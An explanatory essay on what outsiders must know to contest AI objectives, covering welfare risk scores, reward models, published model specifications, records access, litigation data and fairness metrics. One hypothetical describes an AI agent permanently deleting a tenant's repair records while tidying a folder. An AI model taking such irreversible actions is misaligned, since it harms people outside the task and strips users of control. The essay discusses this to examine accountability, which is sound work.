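# How much technical knowledge outsiders need to contest an AI system's objectives

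## What an AI system's objectives are and who can object to them

An AI system's objective is whatever its makers built or trained it to achieve. They may state it in words, as in a document that describes how a chatbot should behave, or define it as a number, such as the quantity a scoring system predicts or the score that training increases. Benefit offices, banks, schools and employers use such systems to make decisions about people who had no part in choosing the objective. How much those people must know about the technology before they can object depends largely on where in the system the objective is specified.

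A hypothetical applicant for income support has her papers in order, but the office writes that a computer has marked her application for investigation and that she will get no money until an investigator has visited. Amsterdam, among other cities, has built a screening system for welfare applications. Her complaint is about the letter, which results from a score. A model compared her application with thousands of earlier ones and estimated the chance that something in it is wrong, say 0.71. The office investigates everyone who scores above 0.6, a threshold for action that somebody chose.

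The score depends on the target variable, which is the measurable quantity the developers trained the model to predict. The office cares about money going to people who have no right to it. Its database doesn't record this directly, but it does hold the results of past investigations, so the developers use "an investigator recorded an error" as a stand-in. The stand-in treats a forgotten form the same as deliberate fraud, and it contains nothing about the files that no investigator ever opened. The decision to build the system at all is more basic than the choice of target variable. The office chose to look for overpayments, but it could have used much the same data to look for people who qualify for support and never claim it.

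### How a score becomes a decision

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) expresses this chain in symbols. The property the decision-maker wants to know is *y*, which here is 1 if the claim is wrong and 0 if it is right. The office cannot observe *y*, so it works from features *x*, such as income, rent and household size. A model estimates the probability that *y* = 1 given those features, and the office flags the applicant if the estimate exceeds a threshold τ.

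Mistakes can occur because the office has wrong data about her or because the model's estimate differs from the true probability. Even with correct data and a perfect estimate, some honest people will score above τ, because the estimate is only a probability. Freiesleben and colleagues, following the philosopher Heather Douglas, call accepting such errors "inductive risk", and they treat the choice of how much to accept as an ethical decision.

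Suppose, for example, that 200 of 10,000 applications contain a real error. With the threshold at 0.6, the model flags 1,000 files, and 120 of them contain an error. The other 880 are false positives, honest applicants flagged by mistake. At a threshold of 0.8, the model flags only 300 files, 70 of them with an error. False positives fall to 230, but missed errors rise from 80 to 130. A better model would improve both options, but somebody would still have to decide how many honest people the office may investigate for each error it finds.

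### How a written rule reaches a chatbot

A parent who discovers that a chatbot has coached a fourteen-year-old in eating very little will find the system's objectives in several places, including the usage policy, which sets the provider's rules on what customers may do with its system, and the model specification, a developer's written description of how its model should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes the company's usage policies, which cover how people should use ChatGPT and its other services, from the Model Spec, which covers the model's conduct. The Spec contains hard rules, which neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can override, and defaults, which they can. OpenAI publishes and revises the Spec. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganised the guidance around five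 values.

Publishing a rule does not change the model. OpenAI describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", with humans as its main audience. Companies have to train the model to follow the rule, and although their methods differ, they usually include the following.

Developers start with good answers to sample questions, composed by people or by another model working from the written rules. They then train the model until it produces similar text.

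Then come ratings. Raters look at two answers to the same question and pick the better one, following guidelines that the developer wrote. Since nobody can rate every answer, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a number *r*, and in the common version the developer fits those numbers so that

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

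An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win about 88%. A reward model is therefore a predictive scoring system, much like the one in the benefit office, and its target variable is the raters' choice. Whether an answer is good for a fourteen-year-old affects its score only to the extent that the raters noticed and cared.

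Developers also use rubrics, which list criteria in plain language and give each one a weight. Anyone who can read the list can dispute the weights. Suppose a rubric for the girl's question gives 4 points for accurate information, 3 for a friendly tone and 5 for suggesting that she talk to an adult or a doctor. A friendly, accurate answer without the suggestion gets 7, and a stiff, accurate answer with it gets 9. If the developer cuts the last weight from 5 to 2, the friendly answer wins, 7 to 6.

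In repeated rounds of reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers, the reward model or rubric scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. These reward criteria (rater guidelines, rubrics and reward models) shape the model directly, and the written specification affects its behaviour to the extent that they reflect it.

OpenAI gives several reasons why its released models depart from the Spec. Training can lag behind a revision of the text, accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts it, or fail to cover a situation. A model can also produce the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. So the parent may be facing a bad rule, a good rule that the reward criteria fail to capture, or a model that fails despite a good rule and good criteria. OpenAI argues that a public text helps people tell "whether a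 behavior is a bug or a feature". That seems right when the rule is bad, but the text helps less when the problem is in the reward criteria. For instance, OpenAI promises to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or unhelpful time spent in the product. A parent can quote that promise, but it concerns what the company rewards in training, so one alarming conversation cannot show whether the company kept it.

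### Explanation, appeal and contest

The woman with the letter can ask for three different things, and officials and researchers often run them together.

She can ask for an explanation under *Article 86* of the EU AI Act, which entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an amending law has since postponed the obligations for this class of system to December 2027, so the right may be of little practical use before then.

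Explaining a decision to the person it affects does not change it. A typical explanation is counterfactual, such as that the model would not have flagged her if her rent had been slightly lower. Freiesleben and colleagues show that when such an explanation conflicts with common sense, this establishes only that the model errs somewhere among cases with data similar to hers, not that it erred in her case.

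She can appeal, and Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that should sway a decision-maker: the office recorded her data wrongly, the model left out relevant facts, or other models equally well supported by the data give a different result in her case. They suggest that the right to contest solely automated decisions, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already grants, should arguably include access to such evidence. All of this evidence holds the office to its own aims. That makes an appeal easier to win, but she can win without changing the objective, in which case the office pays her and the same threshold still catches the next 880 the following month.

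She can instead contest the objective by demanding that the office change, limit or drop it, and by giving reasons that the office must answer. Freiesleben and colleagues mention such arguments, for example that a school's cheating detector accuses too many innocent students, or that using generative AI in an exam should carry no penalty. They set these arguments aside because their method takes the decision-maker's norms as given.

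Many institutions use the narrower meaning when they promise "contestability". *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics and found that most of them understood it as a process available after a decision, such as an appeal. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024) describes a wider usage among researchers, which covers single outputs, the decisions people make with them, and the system as a whole. An office that offers only appeals gives people no way to object to the threshold. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes extending the appeals process to allow such objections, through petitions to amend a rule, periodic reviews of recurring grievances and public statements on how appeals have altered policy.

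*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes and finds that a challenge may begin with one concrete harm, such as an unfair decision, but typically widens to the system's design and the organisation's practices. Some challengers object to a single variable, as with the Dutch childcare benefits algorithm, which treated dual and foreign nationality as risk factors. Others object to the decision to build the system, because they think that use of AI is wrong however well it performs. The challengers were affected individuals, public-interest groups, unions, professional bodies and, occasionally, regulators who lacked the power to settle the matter themselves. Because the study relied on publicly visible disputes, it offers little evidence about complaints that never became public.

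In *Expertise revisited II*, the Cardiff University sociologists Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) divide public decisions about technology into a political phase, which concerns preferences and priorities, and a technical phase, which concerns knowledge about the world. A stake in the outcome entitles someone to a say in the political phase, but only relevant expertise or experience counts in the technical phase. The sociologists add that nobody should pass off a political choice as a technical finding.

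An AI system's objective raises both political and technical questions. How many honest applicants the office may investigate is a political question, and applicants need no training to have a view on it. Whether "an investigator recorded an error" is a fair measure of wrongful payment is a largely technical one. The two are hardest to separate in the choice of target variable, because choosing what to measure also decides what the office will pursue. A person can challenge an output without fully understanding it, as *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) points out, but a decision-maker will find a vague challenge easier to dismiss.

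### Four kinds of knowledge

Challenging an objective involves several steps: finding the rules, understanding them, testing the system, getting expert help, taking part in public consultations, and pressing the agency or company to change. The question at each step is which of four kinds of knowledge the challenger needed.

Knowledge of the situation means knowing the life or work that the system affects. The applicant may know that seasonal workers' incomes jump every spring, so that an honest report looks like a discrepancy in the data. Such knowledge is more than opinion. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, discuss Brian Wynne's research on sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after fallout from Chernobyl contaminated their hills. The farmers knew how sheep and rainwater behaved on that land, and in some respects their expertise exceeded that of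 the government's scientists, who were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans call such people experts rather than "lay experts", but they apply the term only to small groups with special experience. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, trace a similar respect for workers' expertise to Scandinavian workplaces of the 1970s, where workers gained influence over how employers introduced automation.

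Reading knowledge of the rules means being able to work out what a written objective commits its owner to. For example, a parent who understands the difference between a hard rule and a default can ask whether the company behind an app was allowed to turn off a safeguard.

Statistical knowledge concerns rates, samples and comparisons. In the invented example above, 88% of the flagged applicants were honest, and the system flagged about 9% of all honest applicants. An office defending its system will prefer to cite the 9%, and a campaigner who doesn't understand how both figures can be correct will have trouble replying.

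Engineering knowledge means knowing how to build, train and alter AI systems. It takes an engineer to find out whether the bad dieting advice came from the reward model or from a gap in the examples. Outsiders are weakest in this kind of knowledge. Elmqvist and colleagues concede that training foundation models, the very large models on which many products run, involves barriers of capital and scale that no community-based process can realistically overcome. Those barriers limit who can take part in the training, but they are a much weaker reason for keeping people out of an argument over what the training should reward.

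Collins and Evans use the term interactional expertise for the ability to talk competently with specialists without being able to do their work. It falls between having engineering knowledge and having none. They contrast it with contributory expertise, which is enough to add to the field. Their first example was themselves, sociologists who had learned to converse with the scientists they studied, and *Expertise revisited I* (2016) adds high-level journalists. People acquire interactional expertise through long conversation with practitioners, not through reading alone. In a dispute over an AI system, someone with this ability can follow an engineer's answer, notice when the engineer dodges the question, and restate a claimant's point in terms the engineer has to address.

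Collins and Evans argue that a group without this ability should have a representative who possesses it. They suggest that the Cumbrian farmers might have fared better with a Greenpeace scientist speaking for them. AIDS activists in the United States instead learned the language of clinical trials themselves. In their later paper, Collins and colleagues resist stretching the term to cover ordinary citizens who want a voice in technical questions, and on their account, being harmed by a system does not by itself teach anyone to talk to its engineers. A benefit claimant can therefore still argue an engineering point, but usually through a representative, whom she has to find and have reason to trust.

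## Getting hold of the rules and the records

The parent and the benefit applicant each have to see an objective before they can argue with it or find someone to argue for them. This is easier for the parent, because AI companies now publish long documents on how their chatbots should behave, although they keep private most of the criteria used to score answers in training. The applicant's office may have published nothing, but records laws can sometimes force a public body to release its files.

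### What the companies publish

OpenAI has placed its Model Spec in the public domain and keeps earlier versions online. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company keeps the source text on GitHub, a site where programmers store and compare versions of files, and logs updates on the Spec's own site but doesn't announce every update in a blog post. A parent who checks only the company's news page could miss a change to a rule she relies on.

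Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, its family of models, in January 2026, and Microsoft followed with a draft code in September. The constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone build weapons of mass destruction, but it mostly explains values and the reasons for them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews each edit in OpenAI's October revision and contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Someone who objects to Claude's conduct will therefore have to argue more often that the model judged badly than that it broke a rule.

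Usage policies are also public, and they matter even to people who don't use chatbots. OpenAI's October 2025 policies barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as housing, employment and credit without human review. A prospective tenant who learns that a letting agent used ChatGPT to reject them without human review could complain to OpenAI as well as to the agent.

### Reading a specification

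The label beside each rule in the Model Spec is the most useful thing to look for, because it shows who can set the rule aside. OpenAI (2025) defined five levels of authority in the October 2025 version, and Mowshowitz found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged a year later.

- Root: no user, developer or system message can override the rule.
- System: only OpenAI can vary the rule, for example by product or by the user's age.
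- Developer: the business that builds an app on the model can override the rule.
- User: users and developers can override the rule, but only with an explicit instruction.
- Guideline: context is enough. A user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

OpenAI's extra safeguards for users under 18 are among the hard rules, set at the root or system level. If the chatbot broke one of them with the fourteen-year-old, neither the girl's requests nor an app company's instructions would excuse it. A cheerful, approving tone is a default, and if the app company chose it, the parent should complain to that company first. She should also check whose product it was, because OpenAI commits to being open about the important rules behind its models' behaviour in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, but only encourages other developers to do the same.

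Some passages in the Spec are prohibitions, others list considerations for the model to weigh, and others are sample exchanges with a right and a wrong answer. The samples are easy to skip but often the easiest part to dispute. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model is supposed to start on the plan, and it violates the Spec if it begins by asking the user to justify the venture ethically. An anti-smoking group could read the principle behind this, "Assume best intentions", and find nothing to object to, but the sample would show the group that OpenAI considered its issue and decided that the model should help.

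The rule called "Control and communicate side effects" is an example of how much an outsider can learn by reading carefully. Suppose the secretary of a tenants' association asks an AI agent to tidy a shared folder, and the agent deletes repair records that another tenant needed for a court claim. That tenant never used the agent and wants to know whether it broke a rule.

OpenAI's guidance on side effects is a list of considerations. The model should minimise irreversible actions, keep its actions proportionate to the goal, avoid bad surprises and prefer steps it can undo, while balancing all this against finishing the task quickly and well. Permanent deletion seems to conflict with nearly every consideration, but because the guidance calls for balancing, OpenAI could reply that the agent weighed the considerations and misjudged a close case.

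The revision also moved the rule from root level to user level in October 2026. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports that an AI model he consulted saw no functional difference, given what users could already do. As written, the difference matters to someone like the tenant. The root-level rule protected her whatever the secretary wanted, but now the secretary, or the company behind the app, can waive it on her behalf with an explicit instruction.

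So she needs to know whether anyone gave such an instruction, and she can't learn that from the Spec. App developers write instructions that users typically never see, and OpenAI can insert system messages that even the developers may not know about. She worked out what to ask from a public text, without any engineering knowledge, but to get the answer she needs access to someone else's log.

### From rules to values

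In March 2026 OpenAI made a good case for detailed rules. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, it argued, people would have no way to debate which content a model should refuse to provide, and the model would decide. A more intelligent model would not settle the matter, because reasonable people disagree about the trade-offs. Published rules also constrain a company, since it has to make any change explicit.

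Seven months later OpenAI regrouped the Spec under faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also retired much of the detailed style guidance. The company said in its announcement that it did this because more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

Values are easier to discuss than levels of authority. People can have a view on care without knowing what "root" means. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises care as attending to the circumstances of those affected. The tenant who lost her records can make a fairly strong case that the agent showed her no care. OpenAI can answer that the agent was being faithful to the secretary's intent, which is also one of the values and which the company calls the foundation.

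Mowshowitz observes that few people would disagree with any of the five, but that they often conflict, so a specification is about trade-offs. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with hard cases. The shortage of hard examples may hurt outsiders more than the deletion of the rules, because a hard example like the tobacco plan commits the company to one side of a dispute.

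The revision is less drastic than the word "rewrite" suggests. Mowshowitz found the red lines unchanged and the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules remain defaults and that OpenAI keeps firm limits where people need protection. Where the limits are firm, a critic can still point to a sentence and ask whether the model followed it. The rest of the text has become somewhat easier to debate but harder to hold OpenAI to. The company has asked members of the public where they disagree with the new balance, but asking doesn't oblige it to respond.

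### What stays private

The companies behind the leading chatbots keep their reward models and current rater guidelines private. Most also keep private their internal standards on which risky answers to tolerate, though journalists have occasionally obtained these through leaks, as with Meta's chatbot standards in 2025. OpenAI acknowledges that its Model Spec does not fully describe its training or cover every internal policy distinction.

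OpenAI has released a set of test prompts to measure how well its models follow the Spec, and these are the closest thing to a public scoring standard. Each prompt comes with a short rubric that another model uses to grade the answers. Under one rubric, an ideal response is a single haiku, and anything more fails. OpenAI wrote the prompts and rubrics with help from its own models, and at least one researcher reviewed each prompt. Anyone can read the rubrics and object to them, but they measure a finished model and don't show what OpenAI rewarded while training it.

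*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their flagship models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from new indicators and newly included companies, so it doesn't prove that every firm became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, so it is hard to argue that commercial AI development makes disclosure impossible. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how their models are used after release and with what effects. A parent would want the information on use and effects to learn whether her daughter's conversation was an isolated case.

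All this disclosure is voluntary. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* argues that publishing a specification means little unless the company commits to keep publishing, and that companies should also publish the specifications for models they use only internally.

### Prising records loose

Outsiders can get records more easily from public bodies than from companies, because freedom of information laws generally cover only public bodies. Some governments also publish algorithm registers, which list the systems they use. Amsterdam's, for example, describes its welfare screening model. Registers are quick to consult and don't require a lawyer. They are good for learning that a system exists and what the agency thinks it is for, but the agency writes its own entry.

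Records requests and lawsuits can produce more information. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists both among its sources. In Chicago, records requests led to an audit of a police list that scored residents' risk of involvement in violence, and the programme ended. A New Jersey court ordered that a criminal defendant be given the source code of a commercial DNA-analysis program. Both routes took time and professional help, and a court order usually benefits only people already in a lawsuit.

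Access to records can depend on luck, as it did in Rotterdam. From 2017 the city used a model to rank welfare recipients for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, requested the records, and the city handed over code and a list of 315 inputs, which ranged from command of Dutch to caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. People needed no technical training to object to that list. To find out how the model used the inputs, however, the journalists needed to run it on realistic data, which the city had not meant to release. But the evaluation files it sent included web pages with charts, and officials had overlooked that the pages' source code contained the training data, with records of more than 12,000 people.

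Finding the data required knowing that a chart on a web page can contain the data behind it. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* reconstructed the scoring and published the results in 2023, but Rotterdam had already suspended the model in 2021. The accidental disclosure helped accountability, but it was also a serious privacy breach. It exposed intimate details, without names, about the people the investigation hoped to protect, so it is not a good model for a disclosure policy.

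Sometimes a request fails because nobody wrote the objective down. In *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026) spent months reconstructing how a team built a system that sorts proposals on Brazil's national participation platform, where citizens have submitted more than 60,000 proposals. The researchers used 43 project documents and interviews with six people to identify 95 requirements and criteria that had guided the work. The team had formally recorded only 40% of them.

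The unrecorded decisions included the most important one, the choice of categories. The team first let software group similar proposals. When the team asked for higher-level categories, someone suggested a vocabulary that the federal administration already used. The team tried it as a point of comparison and gradually came to judge results by it. Officials found the vocabulary legitimate, but it differed greatly from the language citizens had used in their proposals. No requirements document recorded the shift, which the researchers reconstructed from scripts, slides and meeting notes. The team also never agreed on a threshold for an acceptable result or tested whether the system was useful in practice.

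Ferreira worked on the system himself, and it is only one project with fairly low stakes, so the 40% figure should not be taken as an estimate for welfare or policing. In this case, a request for "the specification" might have produced very little. Anyone drafting a records request should therefore also name meeting notes, presentations, code comments and test results, and ask who approved the categories. If nobody did, the challenger has a strong objection, because the agency cannot give reasons for a choice it never knowingly made.

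### How much difference evidence makes

Stewart, an independent researcher in the United States, has tried to measure how much difference access to such material makes. He collected 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025, covering employment, credit and insurance, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, government benefits and online platforms. He also describes five ways a challenge can fail.

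1. Opacity: the person never learns why the system decided as it did.
2. Explanation without evidence: she gets a reason, such as a short credit history, but cannot check it.
3. Evidence without a forum: she can show the error, but nobody is obliged to hear her.
4. A forum without standards: an appeal body exists, with no stated criteria for success.
5. Standards without remedies: she wins and nothing changes, as when a credit bureau admits a mistake and leaves it on the record.

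Stewart argues that research and regulation have focused on opacity, and he studies the second failure. He coded access as full if challengers obtained inputs, outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. He coded it as partial if they had outputs or could infer patterns from aggregate data. He counted a judgment, an injunction, a formal regulatory finding or a settlement of at least $50,000 as success.

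| Evidence access | Won | Lost | Ongoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Challengers with some access won 101 of their 109 resolved cases, while those with none won 1 of 11. That one win was in California, where public outcry and pressure from legislators led the state to restore benefits after mass lockouts in 2021. The quality of the official explanation made no visible difference. Challengers with access won about 94% of the time whether the explanation was detailed or missing, and all four who had a detailed explanation but no access lost.

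One of the wins was the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's case against iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose hiring software rejected older applicants. The agency could see the pattern across many applications, and the company settled for $365,000. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis with the help of a risk score, and he had no similar set of cases to compare with his own. The state's supreme court acknowledged that opacity was a problem but upheld the use of the score.

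These figures cannot show that access causes victory, and Stewart doesn't claim that they do. Lawyers turn away cases they cannot prove, and challengers with strong cases are more likely to obtain documents. His method also makes the link between access and winning look stronger. He drew regulators' cases from consent decrees, larger settlements and formal findings, most of which count as successes by definition. In borderline cases, he coded access as partial if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim and as none if their claims stayed general, so a rating of "no access" partly reflects a weak case. He did all the coding himself and nobody else checked it, though when he recoded 50 cases two weeks later, his access ratings matched in 47. Another of his tables gives slightly different figures, 101 of 108 and 1 of 13.

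All six cases that plaintiffs lost despite full access involved online platforms. Stewart attributes the losses to Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and concludes that evidence doesn't help when the law doesn't recognise the claim. That conclusion is sensible, but the cases support it less well than he suggests. The Supreme Court decided *Twitter v. Taamneh* under anti-terrorism law rather than Section 230. That case and *Gonzalez v. Google* both ended on motions to dismiss, before plaintiffs normally receive internal documents, so "full access" seems to overstate what these plaintiffs had.

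Even with these objections, specific evidence seems close to a precondition for winning in court, and a good explanation is a poor substitute for it. Resources matter too. Government agencies had access in all 34 of their resolved cases, compared with 23 of 32 for people with private lawyers or no lawyer. Because settlements count as wins, the data don't show how many of the 101 successes changed a system's objective.

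### A right to test, and what a test can prove

Stewart proposes that people should be able to gather evidence without suing. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a person could ask for access to a test version of the system used in the decision. She could then submit up to 50 altered copies of her own file and see how the score changes, without ever seeing the model's internals. In his example, a hiring system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42, below the threshold of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71, and the employer would have to justify the difference. Smaller changes in score could also be grounds for appeal if they moved the applicant far enough in the ranking or fitted a known pattern of discrimination.

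The benefit applicant could ask for a test run with her seasonal wages spread evenly over the year. If her score dropped from 0.71 to 0.45, she would have evidence that the timing of her pay affects the score. She could choose that test and read the result with little more than knowledge of her own situation. However, Stewart would let only licensed representatives query fraud-detection systems, because he fears that direct testing could help cheats. He concedes that most people would need professional help anyway. A dishonest company might also make its test version behave better than the real one, so he wants regulators to run unannounced checks.

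Philosophers have arrived at a similar proposal by asking what a person needs to know to contest a decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving someone enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. They find that the usual counterfactual explanation, in which the office chooses which change to show, is an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. They propose letting people test a limited number of changes of their own.

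Even a striking test result is only limited evidence that the model was wrong to flag the applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues found the same limit in counterfactual explanations. The model may have been right to flag her and wrong to clear the version with even wages. Stewart's design allows for this possibility, because a divergence obliges the office to explain itself but doesn't automatically reverse the decision.

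She also learns little about the objective from testing. Huang and Grote treat the choice of target variable as part of a separate question, justification, which concerns the use of a model on everyone. They argue that this burden falls on developers and institutions, and that ordinary people cannot reasonably be expected to check a model's reliability themselves but are entitled to assurance that competent experts have done so. This division is fair for reliability but less convincing for the target, which people can often judge once they know what it is. One of Huang and Grote's examples is a system that used the cost of patients' healthcare as a measure of how much care they needed. A patient who had gone without treatment because she couldn't afford it could see the flaw from one sentence of documentation, but might not find it by querying the system fifty times.

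## What people without training understand, and what they misread

The patient's objection fits a popular proposal that the public should decide what a system is for and experts should decide how to build it. In *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis on city planning, Mushkani (2026) argues that residents need not set technical parameters but should have power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, with experts working within those limits. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) similarly describes legislatures and regulators issuing general guidelines and experts working out how to comply.

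The proposal requires little of outsiders. A benefit claimant can say that the office should stop harassing honest people, and someone else can work out the formulas. The proposal works only if the formulas contain no further decisions about what the office is trying to achieve.

### Choosing a measure is choosing an end

Choices of means usually affect the outcome, as the benefit office's choice of target variable showed. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) discusses an employer who wants "good" sales staff. The employer may have personable people in mind, but nobody keeps records of who is personable, so the company predicts applicants' sales figures instead. This changes who gets the job, even though it looks like only a choice of means. An applicant who would sell slowly at first but keep customers for years now counts as a poor prospect.

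Passi and Barocas explain how the choice of target, the quantity a model predicts, can disadvantage a group. The quantity may be less common in that group. The records may also measure it less accurately. For example, when police forces use arrests as a stand-in for crime, any bias in arrests carries into the model. Testing won't expose this problem, because the test data also use arrests to measure crime. The available data may also predict the quantity less well for some people, so the model makes more errors about them.

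Sometimes people would object most to the system's target. Some American universities predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. A university can take a $20,000 scholarship, enough to cover one poor student's full tuition at some schools, and split it among four wealthier students who will pay the rest. Over four years, the university gains an extra $240,000. People without technical training can see what is wrong with that, but only if the university asks them about the target. Few people would disagree if it asked only whether financial aid should be "effective".

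Developers don't reliably notice when they are making a choice of this kind, either. Passi and Barocas drew on six months of fieldwork with a company's data science team and found that the team reached such problem definitions through continual negotiation, rarely with explicit attention to values. The team that sorted citizens' proposals in Brazil drifted into its categories in much the same way.

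Mushkani concedes part of the objection, since the thesis calls choosing a fairness metric a normative decision. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) compares lay people making technical decisions to lay people diagnosing illness, but it also warns that decisions about which data to collect and which goals to specify can be highly value-laden. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) had already argued that public values must influence the metrics used to judge algorithms. The division of labour is therefore defensible only if the public's share includes choosing the target variable and the measures of success.

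Handing that share to experts would not make the choices neutral. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate short scenarios about what AI might do. The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did, and they gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging a scenario's overall value. The scenarios were broad, such as AI creating many jobs, so the survey doesn't show how experts would choose a target variable, but it does suggest they would bring their own preferences.

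People without training have opposed a system's whole purpose, as an advisory council that included benefit recipients did in Amsterdam, and have helped write scoring criteria for chatbots. Fairness metrics are harder for them to handle because each one is a formula, and the formulas can conflict.

### One hiring round, two fair results

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a company, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. Demographic parity requires the company to make offers to the same share of men as of women. Equal opportunity requires it to make offers to the same share of qualified men as of qualified women.

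| Offers | Share of all men / women | Share of qualified men / women | Rule satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 qualified men, 15 qualified women | 30% / 15% | 50% / 50% | Equal opportunity |
| 30 qualified men, 30 qualified women | 30% / 30% | 50% / 100% | Demographic parity |

Under the first plan, a woman who applies is half as likely as a man to get an offer. Under the second, the company turns away half the qualified men and none of the qualified women. Each plan is fair by one rule and unfair by the other.

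The company could satisfy both rules by adding 15 unqualified women to the first plan. That would break a third rule, equalised odds, which also requires that equal shares of unqualified men and women get offers. About 21% of the unqualified women (15 of 70) would get offers, and none of the 40 unqualified men would.

Algebra shows that the conflict is unavoidable. Under equalised odds, the company makes offers to the same share *t* of qualified people and the same share *f* of unqualified people in both sexes. It then makes offers to 0.6*t* + 0.4*f* of the men and 0.3*t* + 0.7*f* of the women. These are equal only when *t* = *f*, which means that being qualified doesn't affect anyone's chances. Better engineering can't change this, so somebody has to decide which rule matters more. If the company has 60 jobs and hires only qualified people, equal opportunity gives 40 jobs to men and 20 to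 women, while parity gives 30 to each.

People's views of such a gap seem to depend on how they think it arose. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people about a hypothetical medical system and found that they did not equate fairness with simple statistical parity. Their judgments also reflected beliefs about what caused the disparity. In the hiring case, a woman who knows that the company kept women out of its training scheme has a good reason to reject equal opportunity, because that rule takes the label "qualified" as given. She needs the arithmetic only to see which rule her knowledge counts against.

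### How well people follow a rule

In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people can follow that arithmetic. They gave adults in the United States a short story about a decision, a fairness rule in everyday language and nine questions about the rule. One question was whether the parity rule always lets a hiring manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. It does not, because if the company in the example wanted to make 80 offers, parity would send 40 of them to women, and only 30 women are qualified.

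In the first study, 147 people saw the parity rule and answered an average of 6.2 of the nine questions correctly. In the second study, each of the 349 participants saw one of the three rules. Equal opportunity had two versions, one about qualified people who get no offer (false negatives) and the other about unqualified people who get one (false positives). The mean adjusted score was 0.53 out of 1.

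That score may reflect less than half an understanding, because seven of the original nine questions were true-or-false or yes-or-no, and someone who guessed throughout would get nearly half of them right. The score is also imprecise. The questions had poor internal consistency across the four versions, and the researchers dropped the worst ones from each version separately, which left only four for the false-negative rule.

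People with at least a bachelor's degree scored 0.14 higher than people who had not finished high school. Those who saw the false-negative rule did worst of the four groups, scoring 0.11 lower than those who saw demographic parity. Several participants wrote that they didn't understand why the company was failing to hire qualified people at all, so the odd premise may have confused them more than the arithmetic did. Requiring equal rejection rates among qualified applicants is the same as requiring equal offer rates among them, and the second wording would probably have confused fewer people.

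Another common mistake was to replace the rule with one's own idea of fairness. In the first study, 57 of the 146 people who answered the question said they had done this at least partly. They averaged under 5 correct answers, compared with 7.1 for people who applied only the rule they had read. Saha and colleagues found that these participants were less able to explain the rule but no more likely to dislike it, which suggests they were confused rather than protesting. In a real dispute the mistake is damaging, because an employer can reply that the critic has described a different rule.

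Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. Confidence rose with score in the first study (a correlation of 0.39), but the two were unrelated in the larger second study. People who understood the rule less also tended to object to it less. Saha and colleagues worry that this could leave serious problems unchallenged, though they also suggest that people who understand a rule may dislike it because they see the trade-off it makes. The correlation in the second study was only 0.11, so understanding accounts for about 1% of the variation in how much people liked the rule. The education gap is a better reason for concern, because people with less schooling are often the ones a biased system harms.

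### Explaining the measures and arguing about them

Saha's participants worked alone and took about 16 minutes to complete the survey. *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025), short for "explain, ask, review and negotiate", gave people far more help. Eighteen people with no background in AI each spent an hour with a program that showed eight fairness metrics for a credit-scoring model. If a percentage puzzled them, they could click through to pictures of the individual borrowers behind it. They then ranked their three favourite metrics and said how much unfairness they would tolerate. In a second hour, three teams reviewed the definitions together and tried to agree.

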